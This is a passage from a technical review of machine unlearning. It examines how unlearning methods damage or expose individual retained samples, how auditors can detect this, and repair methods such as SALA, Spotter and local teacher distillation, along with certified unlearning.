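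*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) reports that researchers commonly repeat unlearning from a single trained model, which can give unrepresentative results. In its image experiments, the choice of starting model typically mattered more than randomness in unlearning or retraining. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that the result of unlearning in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters also depended on the path its earlier training had taken. Results from four random seeds were close together for the first few unlearning steps and then spread apart.

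Repeating the unlearning on new starting models shows which samples the method tends to damage. A company with one deployed model can establish that its output on a sample would be unusual for a retrained model, but it can't average away the chance effects in its own model, because those effects reach its users.

Correcting for multiple tests requires no further unlearning runs. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 50,000 samples at or below 5%, the auditor must test each sample at an error rate of one in a million. If the outputs are normally distributed, a sample then counts as damaged only if its output lies at least 4.9 standard deviations from its average after retraining, so the test will miss many moderately damaged samples.

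A milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, controls the expected share of false alarms among the flagged samples. Its limit depends on how many samples are flagged. With 100 flagged samples and a permitted share of 5%, the limit is $0.05\times100/50{,}000$, or one in 10,000, which corresponds to 3.9 standard deviations. This procedure is more useful for an audit, where a few false alarms do little harm.

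Both corrections depend on the far tails of the distribution, which can't be measured with a few dozen models. Using 64 models, Xiao and colleagues found that log-odds on CIFAR-10 fit a normal curve about as well as normally distributed data would. This is good evidence for the middle of the curve but little evidence about events with a probability of one in a million. Without assuming a normal curve, an auditor would need about two million retrained models to set the Bonferroni limit from the highest and lowest outputs.

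### Quantiles and worst groups

An auditor can report how bad the worst cases are without identifying the damaged samples. For example, the auditor could measure each sample's distance from its retraining average and report the 99th percentile for the unlearned model. The same figure for a retrained model that wasn't used to compute the averages would serve as a comparison, and the two should be close if unlearning was perfect. A percentile that is too low can miss the damage. If 100 samples in 50,000 are damaged, they make up the worst 0.2%, so the 95th and 99th percentiles may hardly move while the 99.9th rises sharply.

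Averages over small groups can reveal damage that is too slight to show in any one sample. Suppose unlearning shifts 250 retained couch samples by half a standard deviation each. No single shift stands out, but if the samples vary independently, the random error in their average is about 16 times smaller than in one sample, and the shift is nearly eight standard errors. Samples in the same model do not vary independently, so the auditor should compare the group's average with its averages across retrained models. Testing 100 classes this way also produces far fewer false alarms than testing every sample, about five at the 5% level. However, the auditor has to choose the groups beforehand and will miss damage to a group that nobody thought of.

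These approaches all need retrained models, or shadow models that stand in for them. For CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues trained 64 shadow models in 13.2 hours, 34 times as long as an ordinary training run. The 16 models for ImageNet took 308 hours and those for WikiText-103 took 196, about seven times as long as an ordinary run in each case. Collecting the CIFAR-10 outputs and calculating the averages and spreads then took only 53 seconds, and the results fit into less than a megabyte.

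Scores for individual samples can become extremely reliable with enough models. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) scored every CIFAR-10 training image by how easily an attacker could tell that it was in the training data. It did this twice, with 100,000 models each time. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same in both. Each model took 16 seconds to train, for a total of about 1,000 GPU-hours. Training that many models is feasible for research on small images but wholly impractical for a large model.

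For most organisations, a per-sample audit makes sense when they choose an unlearning method, but much less sense for each deletion request. An organisation that has the compute for dozens of retraining runs per request can instead retrain once and deploy the result.

### Checking against a population of retrained models

Yong, Ong and Chan (*Erased, but Not Gone*, posted June 2026) used the variation among retrained models as their standard. They trained ten reference models on CIFAR-10 with one class deleted. They measured the internal representations just before the final layer rather than the model's answers.

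One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange the same images. Let each row of $X$ and $Y$ be one image's vector in the first and second model. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}.$$

Each entry of the matrix $XX^\top$ measures how similar the first model's vectors are for a pair of images, so CKA is high, with a maximum of 1, when the same pairs are similar in both models. A second measure compares the average shift in the retained images' vectors from the original model to the unlearned one with the average shift from the original model to the retrained one. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two shifts.

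Yong and colleagues allowed for chance by resampling the ten reference models 10,000 times and calculating a normal range from the pairs in each resample. They report a difference if a tested model falls outside the range in at least 95% of resamples, no detected difference if it does so in 5% or less, and an inconclusive result for anything in between. They checked the procedure by testing a retrained model that was not among the ten.

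The table gives the results for retained images. Amnesiac is a form of random relabelling, and UNSIR disrupts the model with learned noise and then repairs it. The two versions of POUR act directly on the representations.

| Model | Retain accuracy (%) | CKA with retrained models | Direction of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal range for retraining | – | 0.914 to 0.936 | 0.44 to 0.65 |
| Extra retrained model | 98.74 | 0.926 | 0.54 |
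| Original | 98.35 | 0.916 | – |
| POUR-P | 98.36 | 0.915 | 0.40 |
| SSD | 97.39 | 0.897 | −0.34 |
| POUR-D | 96.90 | 0.891 | 0.06 |
| SCRUB | 98.98 | 0.819 | −0.28 |
| Amnesiac | 97.87 | 0.786 | 0.28 |
| Boundary Shrink | 84.27 | 0.750 | −0.28 |
| UNSIR | 27.55 | 0.044 | 0.14 |

Every method except POUR-P differs from retraining on both measures by more than chance would explain, and the results for POUR-P are inconclusive on both. The original model's CKA lies within the normal range, which means its arrangement of the retained images was already about as similar to a retrained model's as two retrained models' arrangements are to each other. Most of the unlearning methods made it less similar.

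SCRUB has slightly higher retain accuracy than the extra retrained model, yet its CKA is far below the normal range. In a supplementary comparison with one retrained model, SCRUB shifted the average representation of the retained images 4.6 times as far as retraining did, and in a partly opposite direction. Such differences in representation matter mainly to someone who reuses the representations for another task. Yong and colleagues prove that two models can give identical outputs on every sample while their representations differ, because the final layer may ignore the direction in which they differ.

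The extra retrained model shows why such a check is useful. It had certainly forgotten the class, yet it passed only five of the six tests that Yong and colleagues ran. The sixth, on the direction of the shift for forgotten images, was inconclusive because the model fell outside the normal range in 18% of resamples. One such model is too few to estimate how often the procedure would raise a false alarm.

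The ten reference models took only 0.98 GPU-hours, but they apply to only one forget set. Both measures also cover the retained images as a group, so a low CKA could reflect a slight change to all 45,000 or a large change to one neighbouring class. Yong and colleagues tested only the deletion of whole classes and note that requests to delete individual samples would need new reference models and more local measures.

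### When retained samples become easier to identify

Unlearning can also damage a retained sample without any loss of accuracy. If deleting other data makes it easier for an attacker to tell that the sample was in the training data, the person it came from loses some privacy.

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that this happens even when deletion is exact. They removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that were most exposed to a membership attack and retrained on the other 45,000. They set the attack to wrongly flag one non-member in 10,000. Before the removal, it identified 1.5% of all the training images but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would remain. After retraining, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000. They call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed samples exposes the layer beneath.

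Removing 5,000 random images had no such effect, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The researchers' preferred explanation is that a slightly unusual image is hard to single out among more unusual images of the same kind, and becomes easier to single out once they are removed. For ten images that became much more exposed, removing all 5,000 of the more unusual images raised the attack's advantage over guessing from 0.42 to 0.80, where 1 is certainty. Removing only the 25 most influential images for each target produced more than half of that increase, so the effect is largely local. Close neighbours of deleted data therefore face two risks, because approximate unlearning may weaken the model's fit to them and the deletion itself makes them more conspicuous.

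Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, found a similar rise with a simpler attack that applies one rule to every sample. After exact retraining, the share of retained CIFAR-10 images that the attack correctly labelled as members rose from 80.27% to 90.87%, and on three other datasets it rose by between 6.6 and 11.1 points. These figures do not include the share of unseen images wrongly labelled as members, so part of the rise could come from the attack labelling more images as members, whether seen or unseen.

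An attacker can learn even more by querying the model both before and after unlearning. With access to both versions, Fu and colleagues identified retained samples up to 22.7% more accurately than the best attack on either version alone. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) describes the same danger and notes that the attacker could be the user who asked for the deletion.

For models trained with differential privacy, this exposure may break a promise. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the influence of any one sample, and training adds noise to enforce the limit. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, asked whether the promise to retained samples survives unlearning. Their test uses the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), the share of models trained on a sample that it recognises as such, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share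 of other models that it gets wrong. Apart from a small permitted failure probability, differential privacy guarantees for each sample that

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\le\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=2$, the true-positive rate can be at most $e^2\approx7.4$ times the false-positive rate. A retained sample fails the audit if the ratio of these rates exceeds that limit after unlearning.

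For both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Gu and colleagues trained 500 models on random halves of the data, so about 250 models had trained on each sample. They then applied Fisher forgetting, SSD and SalUn. To save computation, they replaced the usual hundreds of shadow models per sample with two, one trained with the sample and one without, and estimated the variation from 100 flipped, rotated or shifted copies of the image. On CIFAR-10, the two-model attack had an AUC of 0.703, against 0.706 for the full version, and took 0.53 GPU-hours per sample instead of 4.76.

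With $\varepsilon=2$, all three unlearning methods pushed some retained samples over the limit. More samples failed when the forget set contained the most exposed samples than when it contained the least exposed, as expected from the onion effect. Fewer failed under a looser privacy budget. Gu and colleagues plot the failure rates but don't state them in the text, and they give the looser budget as 6 in one place and 4 in another.

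The failures plausibly occur because SalUn breaks a condition of the guarantee, which covers anything done to a private model afterwards as long as nobody uses the training data again. SalUn trains on the retained samples a second time, without the protective noise, so the original $\varepsilon$ no longer applies to the result.

The size of the effect is uncertain, however. The paper's introduction compares the logarithm of the ratio with $\varepsilon$, but the formal criterion compares the ratio itself. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the formal criterion fails a sample when its ratio exceeds 2 instead of 7.4, even if its privacy guarantee still holds. Gu and colleagues also take the largest ratio that any attack threshold gives. Suppose a sample leaks nothing, and one of the 250 models that did not train on it passes the threshold. By chance, the ratio will exceed 2 about 31% of the time and 7.4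 about 2% of the time. In a dataset of 50,000 samples, even the lower rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

This kind of exposure is harmful, but it is not over-unlearning. Over-unlearning weakens the model's fit to a retained sample, whereas exposure often comes from a fit that has stayed the same or become more distinctive. An auditor using exact retraining as the reference would record no damage in Carlini and colleagues' experiment, because the attacked model was itself the retrained model. To learn whether an approximate method adds to the exposure, the auditor would have to compare the attack's success on each retained sample after unlearning and after retraining. Better unlearning could remove only the exposure beyond what retraining produces.

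## Methods that protect individual retained samples

Most repairs for over-unlearning act on the neighbourhood of the deleted data, where the damage is usually concentrated. SALA, one of the newest, instead gives every sample in the dataset its own target. In experiments these methods usually reduce the damage, sometimes greatly, but none has a sound guarantee for each retained sample. Certified unlearning provides one, but few deep networks can meet its requirements.

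### Better answers for the deleted samples

Avoiding target mismatch would require training the model on the retrained model's predictions for the deleted samples, which are available only after retraining. Dolgova and Stich approximate these predictions with Local Teacher Distillation, which uses soft labels (a probability for each class instead of a single answer) from a small network trained on retained neighbours.

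The method ranks the retained images by how closely their representations match the average representation of the forget set, and takes the nearest $k$. It trains the small network on these images with their true labels. The network then predicts class probabilities for each deleted image, and the method keeps the three largest and rescales them to sum to one. Finally, it trains the original model to minimise

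$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\mathrm{CE}\bigl(y,f_\theta(x)\bigr)+\beta\sum_{x\in D_f}\mathrm{CE}\bigl(\hat y(x),f_\theta(x)\bigr),$$

where $D_r$ and $D_f$ are the retain and forget sets, $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's prediction, $\hat y(x)$ is the soft label and $\beta$ is a weight. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss. A deleted couch that looks a little like a bed might get the soft label 60% couch, 30% bed and 10% chair, so the model learns to be unsure about it, much as a retrained model would be.

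The linear theory gives a reason for choosing neighbours. A retained vector that has a cosine of 0.9 with the deleted one leaves $1-0.9^2=19\%$ of the deleted vector's squared length unaccounted for, while one with a cosine of 0.3 leaves 91%.

In the experiment that deleted half of the couches from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the 250 retained couches was 97.4%, compared with 99.7% after retraining. The difference is about six images, compared with about 46 for SalUn. The procedure took 227 seconds, roughly a seventh of the time for retraining.

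However, the local teacher may not be what protected those images. Dolgova and Stich also trained the small network on random retained images, and on the ones farthest from the forget set. The table gives the resulting accuracy on couches, in percent.

| Teacher's training images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | Couch test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |
| Random | 97.6 | 20.0 | 37.6 |
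| Farthest | 96.2 | 15.9 | 37.8 |
| No teacher (retraining) | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |

A teacher that had learned almost nothing about couches protected the retained couches just as well. The nearby images affected the results on the deleted couches, which the other two versions unlearned far too thoroughly, and on new pictures of couches. This agrees with the theory for random labels, in which training on the retained data can restore the retained samples, while predictions on unseen neighbours depend on the targets for the deleted samples. Even with the best teacher, accuracy on the couch test images is 6.6 points below that of a retrained model.

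The forget set here was also easy because all its images showed the same kind of object. If a request covers several kinds, the average representation may not be close to any of them, and Dolgova and Stich expect such requests to need clustering or several teachers.

### Holding the boundary in place

When a request covers a whole class and the retained data is no longer available, there are no neighbours to train on. Spotter, the method of Ha and colleagues, uses altered copies of the forget images instead. It pushes each copy towards the border with another class, as their OU@ε measure does, and trains the model to match the original model's outputs there with the forgotten class removed. The full objective is

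$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{forget}}+(1-\lambda_1)L_{\text{border}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{spread}} .$$

$L_{\text{forget}}$ applies the same matching to the unaltered forget images. $L_{\text{spread}}$ scatters the forgotten class's representations, because Ha and colleagues found that an attacker with a few example images can otherwise restore the class.

Spotter scores 0.023 on OU@ε, where lower is better, compared with 0.122 for DELETE and 0.166 for SalUn. The test favours Spotter because it uses the same kind of altered images that Spotter trains on. Spotter's advantage is more modest on real images. Its accuracy on the 2% of retained test images nearest the deleted CIFAR-10 class is 77.2%, compared with 75.6% for UNSC, 63.9% for SalUn and 81.1% for retraining. This group has only 180 images, so Spotter's lead over UNSC is three images.

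Adding the border term to SalUn raised accuracy on all retained test images from 89.1% to 93.1%. The border term helps less within Spotter. Without the spreading term, accuracy was 94.2% whether or not the border term was included. A strong spreading term lowered accuracy to 91.9%, and the border term brought it back up to 93.4%. Much of the border term's benefit in Spotter therefore comes from offsetting the harm done by the spreading term, which defends against the attacker.

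Ha and colleagues state that Spotter has no formal guarantee and applies only to whole classes. It is also designed to preserve the original model's behaviour, so it would keep a retained image's output steady even where retraining would have changed it.

### Repairing the neighbours afterwards

Cheng and colleagues allow damage to the neighbours and then repair it. The first stage of their method raises the loss on the forget set while holding the average loss on remote retained samples at its original value. A multiplier on this constraint grows whenever the remote loss rises, which removes the need to tune a fixed weight. This stage does not protect the neighbours, and the model's accuracy on them typically falls.

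The second stage trains on those neighbours, but subtracts from each update the part that would change the loss on the other two groups. Write $g$ for the gradient of the neighbours' loss and $V$ for the span of the gradients of the forget and remote losses. The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\bigl(g-\mathrm{Proj}_V\, g\bigr).$$

For a small enough step $\eta$, this lowers the neighbours' average loss and leaves the other two almost unchanged.

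The simple version of this stage went wrong because of an average. The mean loss on the aquarium fish stayed level, but the model relearned some of the pictures and became even more wrong about the rest. Its accuracy on the forgotten fish climbed to 18.87%. Cheng and colleagues therefore constrained the distribution of the losses as well as their mean. They sort the $N$ forget losses from before and after the second stage, $a_1\le\dots\le a_N$ and $b_1\le\dots\le b_N$, and compute the Wasserstein-2 distance

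$$W_2=\Bigl(\tfrac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (a_i-b_i)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

If four losses of 4 turn into 0.1, 0.1, 7.9 and 7.9, the mean is still 4, but the distance is 3.9.

With this constraint, accuracy was 0.00% on the aquarium fish, 98.17% on the other fish and 98.44% on everything else. Accuracy on the other fish had been 52.27% with SalUn and 3.57% with DELETE. The method still misclassifies about 37 of the 2,000 images of other fish and 740 of the 47,500 non-fish images, but these error rates are nearly the same, so the damage is no longer concentrated on fish. The method did less well on the CelebA portraits, where accuracy on the retained faces in the affected class fell from 99.08% in the original model to 85.65%. Accuracy on the other three classes stayed at 99.08%. On the harmless sentences about LGBTQ people, the method scored 88.88%, which was better than any other method that forgot nearly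 as much, but about nine points below the original model.

Whoever runs the method must specify in advance which retained samples are neighbours. This is easy when the classes come in labelled groups, but much harder when one person asks for some photographs to be deleted. The repair also targets the neighbours' average loss. Cheng and colleagues constrain the spread of losses only for the forget set, so a few neighbours could remain badly damaged while the group's average recovers.

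### Rehearsing neighbours more often

A simpler method keeps the usual training on retained data but shows the model the vulnerable samples more often. Xu and colleagues do this for language models with adaptive neighbourhood sampling, part of KARU, a reinforcement-learning method they published in October 2026. On retained questions, KARU rewards the model for the words that state the fact and penalises it for refusing to answer. The sampling makes the model train more often on questions close to the forget set.

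Suppose 40 of 4,000 retained questions are close neighbours. With uniform sampling, one of them would appear in about every sixth batch of 16. With ten times the weight, they make up 9% of the draws, or about three in every two batches. Because the neighbours are few, protecting them this way makes each distant question appear only 8% less often.

Xu and colleagues report that KARU improves the overall forgetting score by up to 30.5% over the best earlier method, with comparable retention, and that each of its components helps. But comparable average retention is weak evidence that the neighbours of forgotten questions are protected. The sampling also depends on a good measure of closeness. A measure that mostly reflects subject matter would miss questions that share only grammar with the forgotten ones.

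### A target for every sample

These methods all protect a group of samples. SALA, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in November 2026, is added to an existing unlearning method and sets a separate target for each sample. The target is the distribution of outputs from models trained on the sample if it is retained, or from models not trained on it if it is forgotten. For classifiers, the output $s$ is the log-odds of the correct label, and SALA describes each target by its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

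During unlearning, SALA adds a penalty proportional to $z^2$ for each sample, where

$$z=\frac{s-(\mu+\epsilon\sigma)}{\sigma}.$$

The offset $\epsilon$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, once per sample in each run, and clipped at ±1.8. Without it, every run would push a sample towards exactly $\mu$, and the outputs across runs would cluster far more tightly than those of retrained models.

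Suppose a retained photograph's target has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With an offset of one standard deviation, the aim for this run is 9.5. If unlearning lowers the output to 7, $z$ is −5 and the penalty is 25 times the sample's weight. At 8.8, $z$ is −1.4 and the pull toward the aim is weak. The penalty grows as the output moves away from the aim in either direction, so it discourages both damage and overfitting. For forgotten samples, it also provides a stopping point, which gradient ascent lacks. By default, a forgotten sample has five times the weight of a retained one, or 15 times if its two distributions are among the farthest apart.

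SALA stops once at least 95% of the samples in each group (retained, forgotten, and hardest forgotten) have $|z|<2$. To choose settings, it tries ten candidates for a few steps each and keeps the one that brings the most samples to $|z|<2$.

SALA's targets describe training on many different splits of the data, which is a weakness for structured deletion requests. If someone deletes half the couches, the model's output on a retained couch should match what retraining without those particular couches would produce. SALA instead aims for the typical output on that couch when other samples are missing.

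### Estimating the targets in one run

The straightforward way to obtain the targets is to train dozens of shadow models. Xiao and colleagues' cheaper alternative, split-and-merge training, produces the targets and the model together:

1. Train one model on all the data for the first 20% of the training passes.
2. Make two copies and train each on a different half of the data for the next 70%. Every sample is then in one copy's training data and absent from the other's.
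3. Save 30 late checkpoints of each copy, and compute each sample's mean and standard deviation over them, once for the copy that trains on it and once for the copy that does not.
4. Average the two copies' parameters and train the result on all the data for the last 10%.

On CIFAR-10 this took 20.7 minutes, slightly less than ordinary training, and the final model was just as accurate. The estimated means had a correlation of 0.92 with those from 64 shadow models for samples outside the training data. The correlation fell to 0.79 for samples inside it, which supply the targets for retained data, and the typical error for these was about 1.1 in log-odds. The estimated standard deviations were less accurate, with correlations of around 0.6, probably because checkpoints from one run are more alike than independent models are. The copy that should never have been trained on a sample was also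 trained on it during the first stage, but skipping that stage made the estimates worse overall.

An organisation has to plan for this before training, because it cannot recover the targets from a model trained in the ordinary way.

### Results with and without retained data

The table compares SalUn alone with SalUn plus each of three versions of SALA. In the last version, SALA's penalty, choice of settings and stopping rule use only the forget set. A lower DNO is better.

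| Method | Retain accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | ToW, CIFAR-10 | DNO, CIFAR-10 | DNO, ImageNet | DNO, WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100.00 | 1.00 | 0.065 | 0.028 | 0.018 |
| SalUn | 98.61 | 0.95 | 0.901 | 0.926 | 0.301 |
| SALA, shadow-model targets | 100.00 | 0.97 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.105 |
| SALA, one-run targets | 99.97 | 0.98 | 0.251 | 0.185 | 0.197 |
| SALA, forget set only | 99.75 | 0.99 | 0.245 | 0.225 | 0.222 |

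SALA damages retained samples much less than SalUn alone. With shadow-model targets, the mean non-overlap on retained CIFAR-10 images can be at most 0.27 (twice the DNO), whereas for SalUn it was at least 0.80. SalUn alone misclassified about 417 of the 30,000 retained images. SALA misclassified about 75 in its forget-only version, about nine in its one-run version, and practically none with shadow-model targets. The forget-only version has the best ToW of the three, even though it does the most damage to retained images.

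"Forget set only" describes SALA's own terms, but SalUn usually still trains on retained data, so the result does not clearly show how SALA would perform without any retained data. On WikiText-103, the versions that need less computation also improve only slightly on plain gradient ascent, which had a DNO of 0.242.

DNO is a favourable test for SALA because it measures the same output that SALA trains the model to match. The fall in wrong answers is more independent evidence. Xiao and colleagues do not report separate results for the retained samples nearest the forget set, so it remains unclear how well SALA would protect the remaining couches. When they tested deleting a whole class, shadow-model targets lowered SalUn's DNO from 0.45 to 0.06. One-run targets lowered it only to 0.27, which was no better than Jia and colleagues' sparsity method achieved on its own.

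Whether SALA with shadow models saves time over retraining depends on the number of deletion requests. Over eight successive requests to delete 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each, it took 47,715 seconds in total, almost five times as long as retraining after every request. At those rates, it would start to save time after about 45 requests. With one-run targets, SALA's total was 461 seconds.

### Testing SALA's bound

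Xiao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the non-overlap and put it at about 0.10 for their usual settings. They assume that a sample's outputs are normally distributed over runs. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the mean output under SALA and the target mean, in units of the target's standard deviation, and let $\rho$ be the ratio of the two standard deviations. The Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) is 1 for identical distributions, and here its square is

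$$\mathrm{BC}^2=\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,e^{-\Delta^2/(2+2\rho^2)},$$

and the non-overlap is at most $\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{BC})}$. According to the proof, if the output falls in its band in 95% of runs, $\Delta$ is at most $2-1.96\rho$. The worst case is therefore the smallest possible $\rho$, and the random offsets keep $\rho$ from becoming too small.

The offsets have a variance of 0.877 after clipping. Because $\rho$ compares standard deviations, its smallest value is the square root of this variance, 0.936, which gives a limit of 0.097. The printed formula omits the square root and gives 0.175, but Xiao and colleagues evidently used the square root in their calculation.

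The measured DNO on CIFAR-10 is 0.1365, which is above the stated limit and below the looser one. This does not refute the theorem, because the limit assumes perfectly known targets, and even retraining scores 0.065 with the available number of runs. But the match is less close than Xiao and colleagues describe, because they compare the limit with a measured value of about 0.11.

A more serious problem is that the theorem requires each sample to fall in its band in 95% of runs, while the stopping rule checks only that 95% of samples fall in their bands in one run. The same 5% could therefore fail every time. Deleting half the couches leaves 49,750 images, and the rule allows 2,487 of them to be outside their bands. All 250 retained couches could be among them in every run. The average would not reveal this either. If 5% of retained samples had a non-overlap of 1 and the rest matched retraining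 perfectly, the retained samples would add only 0.025 to DNO.

The proof also has a gap that affects samples inside their bands. The stopping rule centres each band on the shifted mean, $\mu+\epsilon\sigma$, but the proof centres it on $\mu$. Suppose a photograph's output ends up 1.5 standard deviations above its shifted mean in every run. It is inside the band, so it meets the theorem's condition, but its average output is 1.5 standard deviations above that of retrained models, and the non-overlap is about 0.55. The stopping rule allows this, although SALA's penalty would normally pull the output closer to the shifted mean.

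For the forget-only version, the bound relies on the underlying method to keep retained outputs close to the original model's. The squared change, in units of each sample's variance, must average at most 0.2 over the retain set. This is another average that can miss large changes in a small group. If no other output changed, the outputs for the 250 couches could each shift by 6.3 standard deviations and still meet the condition.

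SALA's experiments therefore support the method better than its theorem does. They show that SALA brings results for most retained samples much closer to those of retraining, but they don't rule out severe damage to a minority.

### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning proves that the whole distribution of unlearned models is close to a reference distribution. The usual form of the promise is the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ condition with which Zhao and colleagues define the goal of unlearning. It holds for every set of possible models, and that is why it protects individual samples. Let $B$ be the set of models that misclassify one particular retained photograph. If the reference procedure produces such a model 1% of the time and $\varepsilon=1$, then

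$$\Pr[U\in B]\;\le\; e^{1}\times 0.01+\delta\;\approx\;2.7\%+\delta ,$$

where $U$ is the unlearned model. The same limit applies to any other retained sample with a 1% error rate under the reference, including samples that nobody thought to check. It applies to groups too. If the reference misclassifies more than 20 of the 250 retained couches in only 1% of runs, certified unlearning does so in at most 2.7% of runs, plus $\delta$. The value of $\delta$ has to be tiny for this to mean much. With 50,000 retained samples, a $\delta$ of 0.00001 allows at most half an extra error on average.

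The guarantee is weaker for difficult samples. If the reference gets an unusual photograph wrong 30% of the time, $\varepsilon=1$ allows the error rate to rise to about 74%. When $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta$ is negligible, the non-overlap for any sample's outputs can be at most 0.46, and lowering that limit to 0.10 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.2. A certificate can therefore permit larger changes than SALA typically causes, but it guarantees that no retained sample exceeds the limit.

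The protection a certificate gives retained samples also depends on its reference procedure. Zhao and colleagues' definition uses ordinary retraining on the retain set, so the certificate limits damage relative to retraining, which is the sense that matters here. Other definitions allow a different procedure that uses only the retained data, such as training with added noise. If noisy training misclassifies a rare bird 40% of the time and ordinary retraining does so 1% of the time, an unlearned model can satisfy the certificate perfectly and still misclassify the bird in 40% of runs.

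Such certificates are hard to obtain for deep networks. Many early proofs assume a convex loss, which has a single lowest value that an update can approach predictably. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and two training runs can end up far apart. Later proofs do not assume convexity, but they typically require limits on the gradients or on how quickly they change, and enough added noise to cover the remaining difference from the reference. Xiao and colleagues note that these requirements can limit performance on large models, and say this is why uncertified methods became the default.

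The noise that hides a deleted sample's influence may also blur what the model memorized about retained samples, which is a particular concern for rare ones.
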